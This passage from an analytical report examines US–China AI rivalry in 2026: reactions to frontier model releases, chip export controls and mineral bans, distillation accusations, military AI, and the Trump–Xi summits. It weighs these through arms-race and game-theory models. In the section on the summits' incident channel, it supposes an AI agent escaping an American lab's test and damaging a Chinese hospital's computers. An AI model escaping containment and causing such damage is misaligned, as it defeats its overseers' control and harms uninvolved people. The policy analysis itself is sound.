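Chinese labs kept publishing models after Mythos. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, both apparently without close official scrutiny. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says agencies had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. A government trying to catch up with Mythos as fast as possible might restrict downloads to protect its advantages, but a government might equally do so to keep a hacking tool away from its enemies. ChinaTalk identifies no new public money for catching up.

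ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, gave a 65% chance to a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies. Irene Zhang thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. Both expected Beijing to make its main decision when China had such a model itself.

Kimi K3 is the newest case and the hardest to judge. Chatham House reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two versions of Claude. It was cheaper to run than the leading American models and free to download. Sacks blamed American regulation and data centre bans. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for lower barriers to open-source AI so that American companies could compete.

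Both used K3 to support what they already wanted. In May, two months before K3, Trump had called off the signing of an AI order because the order might weaken the American lead. In August, after K3, Trump said that America was ahead "by a lot", which suggests that the model had not shaken his confidence. American limits on Chinese access to chips date from 2022, so further limits after July would be weak evidence that K3 prompted them.

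American companies did release open models. Chatham House mentions Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, but Nvidia had published earlier models in that series, and it sells chips that people use to run open models. The four biggest spenders on data centres raised their combined 2026 spending forecast during the year, and their explanations to investors in October were mostly about customers.

### What moved in each case

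| Milestone | Rhetoric | Regulation | Spending | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, 2016 (on China) | Large effect | Little | Rose after the 2017 plan, partly through existing funds | Sped up and promoted an existing agenda |
| ChatGPT, 2022 (on China) | Large effect | New rules, strict at first and then softer | No clear rise in public money | A probable reaction, mixed with a weak economy and chip controls |
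| R1, 2025 (on the US) | Large effect | Little that officials had not begun | Rose, but from plans made earlier | Mostly talk, with some effect on open models |
| Mythos, 2026 (on China) | Moderate effect | Limits under discussion by July | None visible | More caution, no visible acceleration |
| Kimi K3, 2026 (on the US) | Large effect | Used to argue for existing positions | None that can be tied to it | Mostly talk so far |

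Richardson's *k*, the strength of one side's reaction to its rival, seems to be large for what politicians say, moderate for Chinese regulation and small for spending. This fits the earlier conclusion that customers and investors drive most of the American build-out, while China mainly affects Washington's willingness to restrain it.

The direction of the reaction also matters, because a count of reactions would not distinguish restraint from racing. After ChatGPT, China loosened its rules to help companies catch up, as expected in an arms race, but after Mythos its officials talked about prevention. A foreign model that looks dangerous can push a government towards restraint, as in a trust dilemma.

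### How little five cases can prove

These five cases are a small, non-random sample. People remember these models because they caused a stir, so the list leaves out foreign models that nobody in the other capital noticed. This makes governments look more reactive than they are. Kimi K3 and Mythos are also recent, so any budget or law responding to them might not appear until 2027.

Coincidence is also a serious problem, because both governments produce AI policies all the time. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of announcing some AI measure in any six months, whatever its rival does. The chance that a measure would follow each of the five milestones within six months by luck alone would then be 59%. If the government had only a 50% chance of announcing a measure in any six months, it would be 3%. Timing is therefore evidence of a reaction only when the response is unusual, such as a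 sudden change in a budget.

A better study would first list all major model releases in both countries, choosing them by technical merit before looking at the responses. It would record when officials started drafting each policy as well as when they published it. To track spending, it would need monthly figures for chip and server orders, and public spending broken down by project. It could then compare companies' investment plans after a release with what analysts had expected the day before, to exclude increases that were already expected.

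Researchers could also compare a rival's milestones with domestic ones of similar quality, or with models from third countries. If Beijing responds as strongly to a French model as to an American one, it is reacting to the technology rather than to who built it. R1 in China and Mythos in America suggest that a country's own models can influence its government at least as much as its rival's do.

A rival's setbacks would be an especially useful test, since people who want more money for AI rarely publicize them. In 2025 DeepSeek's next model, R2, was reportedly at risk of delay because the company lacked high-end chips. If fear of China had been driving American investment, this news should have slowed that investment a little, but the large American companies went on to plan record spending for 2026.

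## Direct moves between the governments: chips, military AI and talks

Export controls are more clearly aimed at China than company investment is, because no American official would limit chip sales to China if it were not a rival. Some military programmes and everything Trump and Xi agree at a summit also depend on the rivalry. Richardson's *k* is therefore most likely to be large in these direct moves between the governments.

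### Four years of measures and countermeasures

The two governments have traded measures since the American chip controls of October 2022.

| When | American move | Chinese move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | A complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| 2023 | October: tighter limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | July: export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. October: export licences for graphite |
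| December 2024 | Limits on advanced memory chips, and 140 more names on a trade blacklist | A ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April to August 2025 | A halt to sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, reversed in July | Pressure on Chinese companies not to buy the H20 |
| September and October 2025 | Blacklist extended to companies that listed firms own | Broad export licences for rare earths |
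| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to China | Limits on buying it |
| September and October 2026 | Accusations of distillation, then an order to federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | An objection to the order |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that supply Chinese companies | A threat of countermeasures |

China answered some of the US controls within days. Beijing announced the graphite licences three days after the October 2023 rules, and the metals ban one day after the December 2024 rules. Officials must have prepared these measures in advance, so they presumably expected new controls and wanted a reply ready. These reactions are much clearer than anything that followed AlphaGo or R1.

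Root's model, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other, comes closer to describing the exchange over chips and minerals than Richardson's arms-race equation or the simple two-country games do. In Richardson's equation, a country answers its rival's weapons with more of its own, but Beijing answered chip controls by withholding minerals. The simple games are about how fast a country develops its own AI, whereas an export control is meant to slow the rival down.

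Sabotage can be a prisoner's dilemma even if the race to AGI is not. Each government may prefer to keep its own controls whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither had them. They found a partial way out in October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its latest measures. Repeated dealings help sustain the truce because each side can see at once if the other brings a measure back, and a shortage of minerals can hurt a factory within weeks. A secret speed-up in a laboratory is much harder to see, so a pact to slow down AI might not hold even if the trade truce does.

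The truce is fragile too. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by only two months and left technology restrictions and rare earths to later talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials said Chinese deliveries of rare earths were falling short. Beijing may be holding back supplies as an unspoken threat, or its licensing system may just be slow.

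### The rule on data centres abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", American regulators' measure of chip performance. At Nvidia's published speeds, that is about 760 H200s or 330 of the newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one. Developers train frontier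 models on many thousands of chips, so the rule should cover any serious training project.

Exporters also need licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

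The rule exists because of China, but politics in Washington may explain its timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is an odd statement for an agency to make about its own rule, and may be a sign of a dispute between departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later played down differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions.

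In June, when Washington moved to close other "regulatory loopholes", China's commerce ministry only urged the United States to correct its practices, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry also promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect.

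### Who gains and loses customers

Export controls also change each country's domestic reasons for building AI, because they change who sells chips to whom.

In May 2025 Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It had designed the H20 for China, so it couldn't easily sell the chip elsewhere. A ban on a standard chip costs Nvidia less if American companies will buy every chip it can make. Chips that would have gone to China then reach American labs sooner, which speeds up American development a little.

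The controls protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers much as a very high tariff would. Suppose a Chinese cloud company spends $10 billion a year on chips and has to move $8 billion from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can spread their design costs over more chips and learn from a demanding customer, but the cloud company gets less computing for its money. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leaders, and that adapting models to Chinese chips took up engineers' time.

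So the controls reduce what Chinese labs can earn from moving fast but increase what Chinese chipmakers can earn. Beijing's limits on buying the H200 suggest it puts the chipmakers first. Both governments are therefore keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, for opposite reasons. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

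Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Projections in Congress put a Chinese equivalent of the H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system. Graylin judges that the controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that the companies have adapted enough that tightening the controls would now achieve less. That seems right for chips inside China, but it was less true of chips rented abroad, which were one of the main ways companies adapted until the November rule.

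### Accusations of copying

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American labs had complained about this for some time. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

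Distillation makes Chinese progress depend on American progress, because a Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers improves when Claude improves. This is true even if nobody at the lab fears America or cares about beating it. Copying also makes second place more attractive. A successful crackdown on distillation would slow China down, but it would also make second place less attractive. In the RAND model, that can turn China's trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, which would give China more reason to race.

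In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called this discriminatory, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Chinese labs probably lose few sales directly from the order, but it may make private American customers more wary of Chinese AI.

### Military AI

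Spending on military AI is hard to measure. A drone that uses AI may appear in a budget as an aircraft, and some programmes are secret. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly for flying drones. The $1.8 billion it requested for AI in 2024 covered much less hardware, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much spending grew.

China publishes a total defence budget but no separate figure for AI. In one of the few detailed estimates, *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They based this on 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, which they found in purchasing records published by Chinese military units and state arms companies in 2020. The estimate is old and could not include secret contracts.

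There are too few figures to estimate *k* for military AI, as researchers tried to do for the Cold War. The stated aims of particular programmes are more informative. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese strategists had closely studied American plans for AI, including those under the "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which the Pentagon had adopted partly because of Chinese missiles.

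This spending also has other causes. The war in Ukraine showed armies what cheap drones can do, and contractors lobby for drone programmes whatever China builds. But armed forces choose equipment with particular enemies in mind, and the US and China are both preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Of all their forms of AI competition, this one is closest to the definition of an arms race.

The military contest has different payoffs from the commercial one. An American drone is worth less to the Pentagon if China has an equally good one, which isn't true of most civilian software. Catalini and colleagues use ψ to measure how much a state minds its rival's progress, and it is probably near 1 for weapons and much lower for most civilian uses. The military contest also involves much less money. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request is less than 2% of what the four biggest American technology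 spenders planned to invest in 2026.

The military and commercial contests depend on the same chips, so chip controls that officials justify by the military threat also affect a Chinese company that makes a homework app. This gives Beijing a commercial grievance as well as a military one.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Before the Washington meeting, officials discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive.

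In Washington the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term AI. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

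None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments".

An incident channel could still do a lot of good. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab's test and damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. But the governments would use the channel to report accidents, not how fast their labs were moving. It also seems to have been slow to start. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that in November Bessent still described a risk-notification channel as something Washington hoped to build with Beijing, along with an exchange of methods for testing large models. Shared testing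 methods would be more useful than the channel for a later deal on speed, because inspectors would need an agreed way to judge how capable a model is.

Trump and Xi held hands and hugged in Shenzhen but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their most specific agreement, as Bessent described it, was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions.

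This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But compliance would be very hard to verify. An outsider can't tell whether an officer decides on a strike or just approves whatever the computer recommends, and an army could remove the officer with a software update. The word "major" also leaves room for automated drones and air defences. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still had to keep their lead.

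### What a deal on speed would need

Graylin and colleagues asked people at Shanghai's AI conference in July what China wanted from the United States. The most common request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export control lists. Several people also supported an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters. The navies remained enemies, which suggests that limited cooperation doesn't require much trust.

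Verification would be harder. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably China's most capable tester of frontier models, but it also builds its own, and there is little sign that it can legally demand access to other developers' models. Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, so a proposal about losing control of AI would interest them less than one about hackers or biological weapons. The Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its promises, and Graylin doubts that Washington has the domestic support to sustain a deal.

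Several Chinese developers said that labs short of chips test their models less, and that Washington would give them more computing power if it really cared about safety. The developers have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, chip controls make each Chinese model riskier while slowing the labs down.

### Holding back without a deal

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as a licensing system in practice. Washington took both steps without asking China for anything in return.

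This delays the release of models but not the research behind them, so it is less of a unilateral restraint than it looks. A thirty-day delay would be half of a two-month lead but only about a twentieth of an 18-month one. Checking whether a model can break into computers also protects Americans whatever China does, so the government has a selfish reason to do it. The framework does little to reassure Beijing or persuade it to slow down, because Chinese officials can't see the limit. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

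In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on that test.

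Moonshot had its own reasons to do this. It published the model's weights in November, and a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Foreign governments are also less likely to ban a model that is less useful to hackers, and Beijing is less likely to stop its export. Because Moonshot is a company, its choice is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government would give up.

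China's main diplomatic initiative on AI, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), involves no restraint. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South and says Beijing plans to add many more. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

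The organisation mainly helps poorer countries use AI. It may also win users for Chinese models and give Beijing more say over international rules, which makes it a move in the contest for market share. Graylin thinks China's intent is competitive but the programme fits well with the United Nations' plans. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that by emphasising openness, Xi implicitly rejects the idea of a race in which a lead of a few months is decisive.

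### What each game predicts

In a strict, one-off prisoner's dilemma, neither government would slow down on its own. In a trust dilemma, each would try to reassure the other, for example by publishing its limits or accepting inspections. In deadlock, they would discuss side issues such as accidents, but not slowing down.

| Act | Game it fits best | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls and mineral bans | Prisoner's dilemma, over hindering the rival | Protecting home industries, politics in Washington |
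| The 2025 trade truce | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Pressure from businesses in both countries |
| Chinese limits on buying the H200 | Not a strict prisoner's dilemma over near-term AGI | Preparing for a longer race with Chinese chips |
| The AI dialogue and incident channel | Deadlock | A first step towards trust, or self-interest in any game |
| Human control of major military decisions | Trust dilemma, if both sides mean it | A cheap promise that neither can check |
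| American access to models before release | None clearly, since it limits release and not research | Protecting Americans from dangerous models |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking material | Not a strict prisoner's dilemma, if the sacrifice was real | Foreign sales, fear of regulators |

The summits fit deadlock best, but only by a small margin, because a government would want an incident channel in any of these games. Both countries benefit from containing an AI-enabled cyberattack before it spreads through shared software. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States should cooperate with China on safety without slowing down or trusting it, even though they believe both governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

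Suppose someone initially thinks the three games are equally likely, and expects a 95% chance that talks leave the speed of AI development alone in deadlock, 90% in a prisoner's dilemma and 60% in a trust dilemma where trust has failed. Since the 2026 summits left speed alone, they should now put deadlock at 39%, the prisoner's dilemma at 37% and the trust dilemma at 24%. The assumed probabilities are invented, but the summits would be weak evidence with any similar numbers.

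An offer of a slowdown with inspections would be much more informative. A government in deadlock would refuse it even if the inspections were perfect. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might accept it if the penalty for cheating were large enough, and one in a trust dilemma would only need to be sure that its rival was complying. The announced results of the 2026 summits include no such offer.
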